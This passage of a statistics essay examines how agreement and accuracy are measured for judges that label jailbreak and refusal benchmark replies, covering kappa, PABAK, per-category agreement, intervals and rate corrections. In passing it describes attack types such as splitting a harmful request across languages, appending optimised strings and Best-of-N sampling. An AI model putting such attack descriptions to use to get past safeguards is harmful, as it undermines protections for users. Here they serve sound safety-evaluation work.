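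Supporters can respond, based on Gwet's model, that AC1 is meant for judges who read the outputs rather than label them at random. Most refusals are obvious to such judges, so a chance term based on random labels subtracts too much of their agreement. This is a fair complaint about kappa, because nothing in a two-by-two table shows that the judges agreed on 147 refusals by luck.

But the table doesn't show how many items the judges guessed, either, and Gwet estimates that number from the balance of labels alone. If a set contains 75 blunt refusals and 75 detailed recipes, q is 0.5 and the estimated share of guesses is 100%, although no judge would need to guess at any of them. If it contains 150 evasive, borderline replies and both judges call them all refusals, the estimate is zero. The balance of labels depends on the target model and the attack, and it's a poor measure of how hard the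 replies are to judge. Some real judges also give nearly every item the same label. Nova-Pro, for example, approved 98.5% of its own test items.

### A PABAK printed as Cohen's kappa

Some authors use PABAK without saying so. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a jailbroken request as they would to the plain one, and used a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. To check the judge, they labelled 80 replies themselves for whether each fulfilled a dangerous request and 104 for whether each refused a harmless one. They agreed with the judge on 91% and 79% of these, respectively. They reasoned that a random rater would agree half the time, so they calculated (0.91 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.82 and (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58, and called the results Cohen's kappas.

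The formula is PABAK's, since Cohen's uses the judges' own label rates. The mistake probably makes little difference here. Irpan and colleagues wanted hard cases, so they chose prompts on which the judge had given different labels to two models' replies. If they labelled both replies to each prompt, exactly half of the judge's labels were positive, and Cohen's chance agreement is 50% whatever the humans' label rates were. If they labelled only one reply per prompt, it would still be close to 50%.

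The same shortcut would mislead badly on an ordinary run with a safe model. If the judge and the humans each labelled 95% of replies as refusals and agreed on 91% of all replies, the shortcut would still give 0.82, but Cohen's kappa would be 0.05. Readers can detect the substitution when a paper reports observed agreement beside the coefficient, as Irpan and colleagues did. A "kappa" that equals twice the observed agreement minus one is either PABAK or comes from a set in which at least one judge's labels were split about evenly.

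### What a high PABAK or AC1 supports

PABAK gives a limit on how much a benchmark's attack success rate could change if one judge replaced the other. The two judges' rates can't differ by more than the share of replies on which the judges disagree, which is (1 − PABAK) / 2. If PABAK is 0.973, switching judges would change the rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. That is reassuring if the rate is 40%, but if it is 1.3%, the other judge might have found no successful attacks or twice as many. An AC1 of 0.986 gives a similar limit, 1.4 points. Observed agreement gives the limit directly, so authors could simply report the number of disagreements.

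Authors who prefer one of these coefficients can still report kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two legal experts check a language model's summaries of Italian tax cases. They used AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered ratings, because they expected kappa to fall sharply when scores were skewed, and they put the kappas in an appendix with a short discussion of how to read them. Reporting both lets readers see where the coefficients differ, which is usually where one label is almost absent.

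Zhao and colleagues justify dropping kappa by citing Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described its paradoxes. But according to Shankar and Bangdiwala, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on each label separately, rather than a different overall coefficient. For (148, 1, 1, 0), agreement on compliance would be 0, while PABAK is 0.973.

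## The case for reporting the counts and agreement in each category

Feinstein and Cicchetti proposed a separate agreement figure for each label in 1990, in their second paper on the paradoxes. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare the two figures to sensitivity and specificity, which are also reported as a pair. For a refusal benchmark, they are

agreement on compliance = 2d / (2d + b + c)

agreement on refusal = 2a / (2a + b + c)

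Each is the share of labels in one category that the other judge matched. In the table (147, 1, 1, 1), the judges gave four compliance labels between them. Two of the four were for the same reply, so agreement on compliance is 0.50. They gave 296 refusal labels, and 294 of them matched, so agreement on refusal is 0.99.

People who hold this view would print the four counts a, b, c and d before any coefficient, because readers can calculate all the coefficients from them. SWE-Misbehavior omits these counts, so readers have to work backwards from rounded percentages to learn that two of its judges probably caught none of the four rare violations.

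### What a second judge would say

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue that kappa answers a question doctors rarely ask. A doctor who has just read an X-ray wants to know how likely a colleague is to read it the same way. Kappa instead relates the doctors' disagreements to how much the patients in the sample vary. The paper's example has two rheumatologists checking 46 pairs of X-rays for worsening joint damage, with counts made up to resemble a real study:

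| Order of the X-rays | Both see worsening | They disagree | Neither sees worsening | Kappa | Agreement on worsening | Agreement on no worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By date | 33 | 8 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Random | 13 | 8 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The rheumatologists agree on 38 of the 46 pairs either way, but kappa is higher for the random order. The last two columns show that when the rheumatologists know the order, a colleague is more likely to confirm a finding of worsening and less likely to confirm a finding of none. Which matters more depends on what the doctor will do with the result.

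De Vet and colleagues still recommend kappa for testing whether a test can pick out the abnormal cases in a population. Kappa's defenders draw the same distinction between agreement and reliability, so the two sides disagree mainly about what readers want to know. Readers of a refusal benchmark probably want to know both whether the judge can tell the labels apart and whether another judge would confirm the compliances it reported.

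Readers can't answer the second question from raw agreement when compliances are rare. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows that raw agreement is an average of the agreement figures for the two categories, weighted by how often the judges use each label. If 99% of the labels are refusals, agreement on compliance gets only 1% of the weight.

The separate figures can also show that a low kappa reflects a real problem. *Challenges Encountered When Evaluating an Antibody-Detecting Point-of-Care Test for Taeniosis* compared tests for tapeworm infection in a Zambian community where few people tested positive. Kappa was low for every pair of tests. The lopsided results could have caused this, so the researchers also calculated agreement on positives and negatives. Agreement on negatives was high, but the two stool tests had no positive result in common,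 and two tests based on the same antigen reached only 7% agreement on positives. A clinic's choice of test would therefore have changed which people it treated.

### Which judge flags more

Neither category's agreement figure shows which judge flags more replies, because both formulas use only the sum b + c. To show this, an author has to report b and c separately.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They tested whether language models refuse less often when one part of a harmful request is in Chinese or Spanish and the rest is in English. Two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, judged separately whether each reply refused and whether it gave useful help with the harmful request. Compliance here means giving such help, and the tables below count every other reply as a refusal.

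In a pilot run with 2,376 replies from Gemini, the first judge labelled 152 replies compliance. The second judge agreed on 147 of those, labelled the other 5 refusal, and labelled another 266 replies compliance. Both judges labelled the remaining 1,958 refusal. Observed agreement is 0.886 and kappa is 0.471. Agreement is 0.52 on compliance and 0.94 on refusal.

Landis and Koch would call that kappa "moderate", which suggests that the two judges often confuse the labels, but 266 of their 271 disagreements went the same way. The second judge agreed with 97% of the first judge's compliance labels, while the first agreed with only 36% of the second's. The second judge apparently has a lower bar for calling a reply harmful. The attack success rate is 17.4% by its labels and 6.4% by the first judge's.

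Kappa would have been much the same if neither judge had been stricter. Splitting the 271 disagreements almost evenly gives (1958, 136, 135, 147), which has a kappa of 0.46 and leaves agreement on compliance at 0.52. The judges would then report nearly identical attack success rates while often disagreeing about which replies complied. An author with that table should probably look for ambiguity in the instructions, whereas an author with the real table should ask how much detail a reply needs before it counts as harmful.

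The direction of the judges' disagreement also affects which findings a reader can trust. In the pilot, a prompt counted as a success if either of its first two replies complied. By that measure, translating the harmful part of the request raised the compliance rate by 11.5 percentage points according to the first judge and 9.9 points according to the second. These estimates are close, even though one judge counted almost three times as many compliances overall. The pilot is therefore much better evidence for the effect of translation than for any particular attack success rate.

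The same judges reached a kappa of 0.955 on the separate question of whether a reply refused, with 25 disagreements one way and 24 the other. Those figures imply that about 64% of replies got one label and 36% the other, a more even split than for harmful help. The more even split explains only part of the difference in kappa, because the judges also disagreed on far fewer replies, 49 instead of 271.

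Zhou and colleagues then used both judges in their main study, with new prompts:

| Target model | Table (a, b, c, d) | Observed agreement | Kappa | Agreement on compliance | Agreement on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, pilot | (1958, 266, 5, 147) | 88.6% | 0.471 | 0.520 | 0.935 |
| Gemini, main study | (2443, 45, 1, 183) | 98.3% | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.991 |
| DeepSeek, main study | (2542, 31, 0, 118) | 98.8% | 0.878 | 0.884 | 0.994 |
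| GPT-5.4-mini, main study | (2668, 18, 4, 1) | 99.2% | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.996 |

For DeepSeek, kappa was only 0.213 in the pilot. Zhou and colleagues think this was plausibly due in part to the rarity of compliances there, 1.0% compared with 4.4% in the main study. Gemini's kappa also rose, but judging by the counts, this was because the second judge stopped flagging so many replies that the first judge didn't. The second judge's compliance rate fell from 17.4% to 8.5%, while the first judge's hardly changed, going from 6.4% to 6.9%. The judges had new prompts and had also begun reading whole replies instead of at most 4,000 characters, and the counts don't show which change made the difference.

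The GPT-5.4-mini row has the highest observed agreement and the lowest kappa. The second judge again labeled more replies as compliant than the first did, but it agreed on only one of the five that the first judge had labeled compliant, so a lower threshold can't fully explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues advise against ranking this model's compliance rate against the others.

The direction of disagreement can also help outside safety research. *Molecular Docking of Natural Products*, a review of chemistry papers, used ChatGPT and then Claude to check 75 papers against seven yes-or-no criteria. The two models agreed on 516 of 525 decisions, and in the other nine Claude found something in the full text that ChatGPT had not detected. If Claude was right, ChatGPT sometimes missed a criterion that a paper met but never marked one as met when it wasn't, which is more useful to know than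 the review's kappas of 0.786 to 1.

With more than two judges, the simplest addition is the rate at which each judge assigns each label. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. Four of them call between 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Leaving out the fifth raises average pairwise agreement from 73% to 88% and kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. Readers given only a single coefficient for all five would think the problem was general, when most of the disagreement comes from one person. Authors can also break disagreements down by type of item, as Khandelwal did for AdversaBench, where the panel split on none of the reasoning prompts but a third of the instruction-following ones.

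### Averaging across benchmarks

Authors who test a model on several benchmarks may want one agreement figure for the whole paper. Here is an invented example in which two judges label a safe model's replies on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark (invented results) | Table (a, b, c, d) | Observed agreement | Kappa | Agreement on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | (143, 2, 1, 4) | 98.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
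| JailbreakBench | (100, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | undefined | undefined |
| StrongREJECT | (149, 1, 0, 0) | 99.3% | 0 | 0 |

The mean kappa depends on how the author treats the undefined value. It is 0.24 if the value counts as 0, 0.36 if the author drops it and 0.57 if it counts as 1. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first two are "fair" and the third is "moderate". An author who adds the counts together first gets (392, 3, 1, 4) and a kappa of 0.66, which is "substantial". A reader who sees only "average kappa" can't tell which of these the author calculated.

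Adding the counts is the most defensible of the four methods because it doesn't require inventing a value for JailbreakBench. Vanbelle and colleagues prefer a similar method for combining pairs of judges, averaging the numerators and denominators separately and then dividing. Adding the counts for agreement on compliance across the three benchmarks gives 8/12, or 0.67, with JailbreakBench adding zero to both the numerator and the denominator.

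But the combined kappa still mostly reflects HarmBench, which supplied 11 of the 12 compliance labels. Removing all 100 JailbreakBench replies changes it only from 0.662 to 0.660. Readers who see "kappa = 0.66 across three benchmarks" will think the judges performed well on all three, although two of the benchmarks provided almost no evidence. Moons and Vandervieren similarly warn that a kappa paradox within one category can be hard to notice in their own combined coefficient, and they recommend checking each category's value. Pooling across target models causes further problems because their refusal rates differ.

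The best solution for three benchmarks is to print three rows. They take up little space, and readers can interpret them without the average.

### Intervals for zero, one or a few compliances

The attack success rate also needs an interval, but the usual one, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when compliances are rare. With one compliance in 150 replies, it runs from −0.6% to 2.0%. With none, it runs from 0% to 0%, although 150 replies can't prove that the model never complies. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that such intervals can also perform poorly for agreement figures when there are few items or agreement is above 0.90.

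Two better intervals are in common use. An *exact interval* includes every true rate that could fairly easily have produced the observed count. More precisely, it excludes a rate if the chance of a count at least that high, or at least that low, would be below 2.5%. A *Wilson interval* includes every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. For k compliances in n replies, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

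[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For one compliance in 150, the exact interval is 0.02% to 3.7% and the Wilson interval is 0.1% to 3.7%. With no compliances, the upper limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²). Zhou and colleagues' intervals for GPT-5.4-mini follow this formula. In seven of their nine language combinations, the first judge found no compliances among 190 replies, and the paper gives an interval of 0.0% to 2.0% for each.

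The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same situation. If the true compliance rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If none of 150 replies complies, the true compliance rate could therefore be as high as about 2%. This limit is a little lower than the 2.5% at the top of the two-sided Wilson interval because it is a one-sided 95% limit.

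In these formulas, n should be the number of different requests. Suppose a team sends 150 requests ten times each and gets 1,500 refusals. The rule of three with n = 1,500 gives a limit of 0.2%, which is right only if ten replies to one request are as informative as replies to ten different requests. If the model always treats the same request the same way, the repeats add no information and the limit is still 2%. The correct limit is probably between the two, and 2% is the safer figure to report. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini's seven sets of 190 refusals add up to 1,330, but n should still be 190 because they all come from the same 190 harmful behaviours.

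Resampling should follow the same principle. When Zhou and colleagues checked their judges against human labels on 185 replies, some replies answered versions of the same request. They therefore drew bootstrap samples of 118 whole behaviours, keeping each behaviour's replies together.

Agreement on compliance can have an interval as well. Of the replies that at least one judge labelled compliance, the share that both did is d/(b + c + d), known as the Jaccard coefficient. Because this is an ordinary proportion, an exact interval works for it if the replies are independent. Writing J for the coefficient, Vanbelle and colleagues give the conversion

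agreement on compliance = 2J / (1 + J)

In the invented HarmBench table, J is 4/7, with an exact interval of 0.18 to 0.90. This converts to an agreement on compliance of 0.73, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.95. For GPT-5.4-mini, J is 1/23, and the interval for agreement on compliance is about 0.002 to 0.36. That interval should be somewhat wider because the replies share behaviours, but 23 flagged replies were still enough to show that the two judges agreed poorly on that model's compliances.

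### What to write for each benchmark

For the invented results, an honest report could say the following, with 95% Wilson intervals for the attack success rates.

For HarmBench:

> The first judge labelled 5 of 150 replies compliance (3.3%, interval 1.4% to 7.6%) and the second labelled 6 (4.0%, interval 1.8% to 8.5%). Both gave that label to the same four replies. They disagreed about three others, one that only the first judge labelled compliance and two that only the second did. Agreement was 0.73 on compliance and 0.99 on refusal, and kappa was 0.72. The agreement on compliance depends on seven replies, and its interval is 0.31 to 0.95.

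For JailbreakBench:

> Both judges labelled all 100 replies as refusals, giving an attack success rate of 0% (interval 0% to 3.7%). Kappa and agreement on compliance are undefined. These replies provide no evidence that either judge would recognise a compliant reply.

For StrongREJECT:

> The judges agreed that 149 of 150 replies were refusals. The first judge called the remaining reply a refusal and the second called it compliance, so the attack success rate is 0% (interval 0% to 2.5%) by the first judge's labels and 0.7% (interval 0.1% to 3.7%) by the second's. Kappa and agreement on compliance are both 0 because of this one reply.

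The author should also describe what was in the StrongREJECT reply. Only eight replies across all three benchmarks received a compliance label from either judge, so a person could read them in a few minutes. The intervals don't account for errors by the judges, and correcting the rates for those errors requires human labels.

### Objections

One objection is that agreement on compliance fails in the same cases as kappa. It is undefined (0/0) when neither judge labels any reply a compliance. When the counts are (147, 1, 1, 1), it is 0.50, and changing one label can raise it to 0.80 or lower it to 0. It also depends on prevalence. For two judges, each with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, it falls from 0.88 when half the replies are compliances to 0.06 when one in a thousand is. An author therefore can't use it to rank judges tested on different target models.

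These points weaken the claim that the category figures solve kappa's problems. As shared refusals multiply, kappa approaches agreement on compliance, and in the GPT-5.4-mini row kappa is already 0.081 and agreement on compliance is 0.083, so the counts are more useful than the category figures. Counts such as "one shared compliance and two disputed ones" are defined for every table, and readers can see at once how little evidence they contain.

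*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* makes a different criticism of the same formula under the name F1, which machine-learning researchers use for a classifier's accuracy on one class. F1 ignores agreement on the other label and has no natural zero. The paper says a neutral result should be about 0.5 and suggests rescaling F1 to 2 × F1 − 1 so that neutral becomes 0. Reporting agreement on refusal as well deals with the first problem. The rescaling would make the second worse for a refusal benchmark, because 0.5 is neutral only when the labels are balanced. If two unrelated judges each label 1% of replies as compliance, their agreement on compliance will be about 0.01, which the rescaling would turn into −0.98.

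That leaves the lack of any correction for chance. If the judges' compliance rates are P₁ and P₂ and their labels are unrelated, the expected agreement on compliance is about

E = 2P₁P₂ / (P₁ + P₂)

For the invented HarmBench table, E is 0.036, so chance explains very little of the observed 0.73 agreement on the rare label. Chance explains much more of the agreement on refusal, the common label, because unrelated judges with the same rates would reach about 0.96, compared with the observed 0.99.

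*Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) suggests that researchers who care about one category should adapt a chance-corrected statistic to it. The obvious way is to subtract E from agreement on compliance and divide by 1 − E. For HarmBench, that gives (0.727 − 0.036) / (1 − 0.036) = 0.717, which is Cohen's kappa. The same correction to agreement on refusal also gives 0.717. Both corrected figures equal kappa in every two-by-two table where kappa and both category figures are defined, so the correction removes the difference that was the reason for reporting them separately. An author who wants a chance correction should print kappa beside the counts and leave the category figures uncorrected.

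## The case for testing judges against human labels on a richer sample

If two judges miss the same compliance, it counts as a shared refusal and makes their agreement look better. Critics of agreement figures therefore want authors to compare each judge with human labels and report its sensitivity and specificity. Authors can measure sensitivity only on replies that truly comply, and an ordinary run with a safe target model contains very few of them. If a judge catches all ten compliances in a sample, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is 69% to 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval is 82% to 95%. At 1% prevalence, someone would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100 compliances, so these critics recommend a sample with a higher proportion of them.

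### Judges that share mistakes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compares four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, with human labels for 6,642 replies to 100 HarmBench requests. The replies came from four target models under five attacks. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, but the team's own 2,370 labels and the 4,272 it paid for add up to 6,642.) On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that every other judge had mislabelled. If their errors had been unrelated, their accuracy would have been about the same in both cases.

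*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in seven judges of Chinese replies. All seven caught fewer unsafe replies when the attack rewrote the request as an acrostic, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem.

Some teams nevertheless use other models' labels as the reference. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses the majority vote of seven judges. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) estimate the accuracy of a language-model judge and of a security scanner's built-in judges, most of which follow simple rules such as keyword matching. Their reference is a second language model, whose labels they checked against some human ones. Such comparisons are cheap and show where judges differ, but when a judge and the reference make the same mistake, they count the judge's label as correct.

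The "coin flip" result in Schwinn and colleagues' title comes from a filtered, balanced sample. They asked people to label only replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. People called 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round.) The team then balanced the harmful and harmless replies so that guessing would be right half the time, and the other judges did little better than that.

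Those judges may do much better on an ordinary run. Suppose StrongREJECT's judge wrongly flags 2% of refusals, and a second judge wrongly flags half of those and no others. The second judge's specificity is 99%, but it gets only half the refusals right in a sample selected this way. The sample also can't show how many compliances StrongREJECT's judge missed, since nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag.

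### How accurate the benchmarks' judges are

All three benchmark teams checked their judges against human labels in 2024. The HarmBench classifier made 41 errors on about 600 replies, which is roughly 93% agreement. Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless examples to their 200 replies to jailbreak prompts. On all 300, their Llama-3-70B judge agreed with the human majority 90.7% of the time, missed 5.5% of compliances and wrongly flagged 11.6% of refusals. Souly and colleagues compared numeric scores, which give no sensitivity or specificity until someone chooses a cutoff.

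Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, retested the HarmBench classifier on 596 replies from its own validation set, along with three small general-purpose models that followed a short prompt. The published precision and recall are enough to recover the counts. People labelled 270 of the replies compliance, or 45%:

| Judge | Compliances caught | False alarms | Attack success rate it would report |
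|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 of 270 | 52 of 326 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 of 270 | 41 of 326 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 of 270 | 3 of 326 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 of 270 | 2 of 326 | 3.0% |

The classifier made 59 errors here, while Mazeika and colleagues counted 41 on nearly the same replies. Gao ran a compressed copy, but its labels matched the original's stored labels on 98.7% of replies, so compression explains at most eight of the extra errors. Gao did not tune the prompt for the general-purpose models, which may partly explain their poor results.

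Mu's September 2026 comparison covers the other two benchmarks, although it ran their prompts on a substitute model. One of its two datasets, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies, and people labelled 73 of them successful. The other has 400 replies, and the printed scores imply that about 53% are compliances if partial successes are included. The best judge on both datasets was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. On JailMeter-Eva, it identified 67 of the 73 compliances, with ten false positives.

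Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, provide the case closest to a safe target model. They attacked two Llama models with 520 harmful requests each, adding an optimised string of characters to every request, and one author labelled all 1,040 replies. Only 48, or 4.6%, were compliances. Here are the results for the three benchmarks' judges across these samples, reconstructed where necessary from the published rates:

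| Judge | Human-labelled sample | Share of compliances | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 45% | 97% | 84% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 4.6% | 56% | 99% |
| JailbreakBench, Llama-3-70B | Chao and colleagues | 37% | 95% | 88% |
| JailbreakBench, substitute model | Mu, JailMeter-Eva | 22% | 75% | 88% |
| StrongREJECT, substitute model | Mu, JailMeter-Eva | 22% | 89% | 94% |

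A judge's measured specificity depends heavily on which replies were in the sample. JailMeter-Eva leaves out explicit refusals, so its specificities come only from replies that a judge could plausibly mistake for compliance.

### When few replies comply

When 1% of replies comply, the judge from the earlier examples, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, reports an attack success rate of 2.9%, and only 31% of its flags are right. The false alarms do most of the damage, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation:

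relative error = false-alarm rate / true rate − (miss rate + false-alarm rate)

If 1% of outputs comply, and the judge misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 2% of refusals, the relative error in the reported compliance rate is 0.02/0.01 − (0.10 + 0.02) = 1.88. The judge therefore reports 2.9%, which is 188% too high. Halving the false-alarm rate would lower the reported rate to 1.9%. Catching every compliance would raise it slightly, to 3.0%.

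Attacks that sample many replies make this worse. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in Schwinn and colleagues' study, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. Even a judge with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about ten of 10,000 refusals, so the attack would appear to succeed on nearly every request even if the target model never complied.

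Wan and colleagues' results show the same problem with real judges. Five of the eight judges they tested are listed below. The two prompted judges both use GPT-4o.

| Judge | Compliances missed | False alarms | Share of flags that were right | Reported rate | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prompt with criteria | 9 of 48 | 8 | 83% | 4.5% | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 of 48 | 20 | 69% | 6.3% | 0.79 |
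| HarmBench classifier | 21 of 48 | 6 | 82% | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| 1-to-5 scale without criteria | 16 of 48 | 16 | 67% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 of 48 | 45 | 22% | 5.6% | 0.21 |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%, close to the judge in the calculation. About 69% of its flags are correct when compliances make up 4.6% of the outputs, as they do in this run. If compliances made up 1%, about 32% of its flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

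The HarmBench classifier and the 1-to-5 scale have the same kappa but need different remedies. The classifier misses many compliances, so the rate it gives is too low. The scale's 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancel out, so its rate matches the human one exactly, and it would be a fair choice for estimating the rate on this run. But a third of its flags are wrong, so it would be a poor choice for picking out harmful replies to study.

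Authors can report the direction of a judge's errors even when kappa is high. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that take audio input, prints a full table for 500 replies. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, and kappa was 0.81. *SARSteer* concludes from those counts that its attack success rates are upper bounds.

Gao suggests correcting for false alarms by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This works well on Gao's sample, where 52.9% × 0.835 gives 44.1% and the true rate is 45.3%. But precision depends on prevalence. If only 1% of replies complied and the HarmBench classifier kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 16.8% of them. Multiplying by 0.835 would still leave 14.0%, because the classifier's actual precision would be about 6%. Gao advises authors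 to measure precision on replies from the same data, which is essential when the true rate is near zero.

### Correcting the attack success rate

A better-founded correction uses sensitivity and specificity. The rate a judge reports is made up of compliances it catches and refusals it mislabels:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

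true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, the formula gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.01, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the run and the human-labelled sample. It also shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. This judge's two kinds of error balance at a true rate of 16.7%, so it will tend to overstate the rate for any model with a lower true rate.

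When the rate is near zero, small errors in the estimate of specificity change the corrected rate a lot. If the estimate were 0.99 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be 2.1%, and at 0.97 it would be −0.1%. An estimate based on 1,000 human-labelled refusals has a margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points, so errors nearly this large are to be expected. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the corrected rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

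Negative corrected rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on a judge of film recommendations, using a specificity estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Its classifier labelled 91 of 94 negative cases correctly, so any observed rate below 3.2% is corrected to zero. Such a zero means only that the judge flagged no more outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate would produce.

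*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. If a model passes when its true failure rate is below some threshold, the judge's reported rate should be below

false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × threshold

For a threshold of 1% and the judge above, the pass mark is 2.88%. Using this pass mark avoids reporting a negative rate, but it still depends on the same uncertain specificity.

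*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. It takes the judge's rate over the whole run and subtracts the judge's average error in a random human-labelled sample:

true rate ≈ judge's rate − average of (judge's label − human label)

with compliance counted as 1 and refusal as 0. In 1,000 randomly chosen replies, the judge in the example would raise about 20 false alarms and miss one compliance, a net error of 19, or 1.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from 2.9% gives 1.0%.

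Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to make the variance as small as possible. Their formulas also show how many human labels each method needs. The figures below are for a true rate of 1%, a margin of 0.5 percentage points either way, and a judge that has labelled a very large run:

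| Method | Randomly chosen replies that people must label |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | about 4,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 3,100 |
| Human labels alone | about 1,500 |
| PPI++ | about 1,100 |

When the compliance rate is near zero, the two simpler corrections need at least twice as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the judge. False alarms outnumber true compliances so heavily that the judge adds more noise than information. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight of only 0.31, which saves about a quarter of the human labeling. Lee and colleagues likewise find that their correction beats human labels alone only for some combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity.

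### Choosing which replies people should label

Random sampling wastes most of the human labels on obvious refusals. It is more efficient to have people label every reply that any judge flags, plus a random sample of the replies that all the judges call refusals.

Suppose a run has 10,000 replies. The judges flag 300 between them, and people confirm 90 of these as compliances. People also label 300 replies drawn at random from the other 9,700. Each of these stands for 9,700/300, or 32.3, unflagged replies, so

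estimated compliances = confirmed flags + 32.3 × compliances found in the draw

Specificity needs the same weighting. The 600 labelled replies include 210 false alarms and, if the draw contains no compliances, 300 correctly labelled refusals. The panel's weighted specificity is then 9,700/9,910, or 97.9%, but without weights it would appear to be 300/510, or 59%.

The judges may have missed compliances even if the draw contains none. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged replies, or 97, could still be compliances. The run could therefore contain 90 to 187 compliances, and the panel's sensitivity could be as low as 48%. One compliance in the draw would raise the estimated total to 122 and lower the estimated sensitivity from 100% to 74%, much as one reply can change kappa. Labelling more replies helps. If about 2,900 drawn replies contained no compliances, the upper limit on missed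 compliances would fall to ten.

Because Wan and colleagues labelled every reply, we can check how the design would have worked on their run. Between them, their eight judges flagged 122 of the 1,040 replies as compliances. Llama Guard 3 missed only three compliances, so the 918 replies that all eight judges called refusals can contain at most three. People could have labelled just the 122 and found at least 45 of the 48 compliances. A random sample of 100 from the other 918 would probably have contained none, and the rule of three would then have given an upper limit of about 28 missed compliances, far above the actual maximum of three.

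An author can oversample unflagged replies that look suspicious, such as those that don't open with a refusal, as long as they weight each reply by the inverse of its chance of selection. This makes it easier to find missed compliances but harder to rule them out, because fewer draws come from the replies that look like plain refusals. If 9,200 of the 9,700 replies look like plain refusals and only 100 of the 300 draws come from them, finding no compliances in those 100 still allows for as many as 276 among the 9,200.

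Some runs won't contain enough compliances however people sample them. Yang and colleagues sent 538 plain requests to each of four models, and only 0.93% to 3.35% of the replies were unsafe, or between 5 and 18 per model. When the team disguised the requests in various ways, the rates rose to between 11.7% and 30.1%, and the team tested its seven judges on those replies. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) offers another source of compliances, a set of 11,100 human-reviewed replies to JailbreakBench's harmful requests. In that set, plain requests succeeded 4.9% of the time, and requests rewritten in a different tense succeeded 47.8% of the time. Compliances from outside the original run can show whether a judge recognises compliance at all, but weighting can't make them represent that run, because they weren't sampled from it.

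### Errors in the human labels

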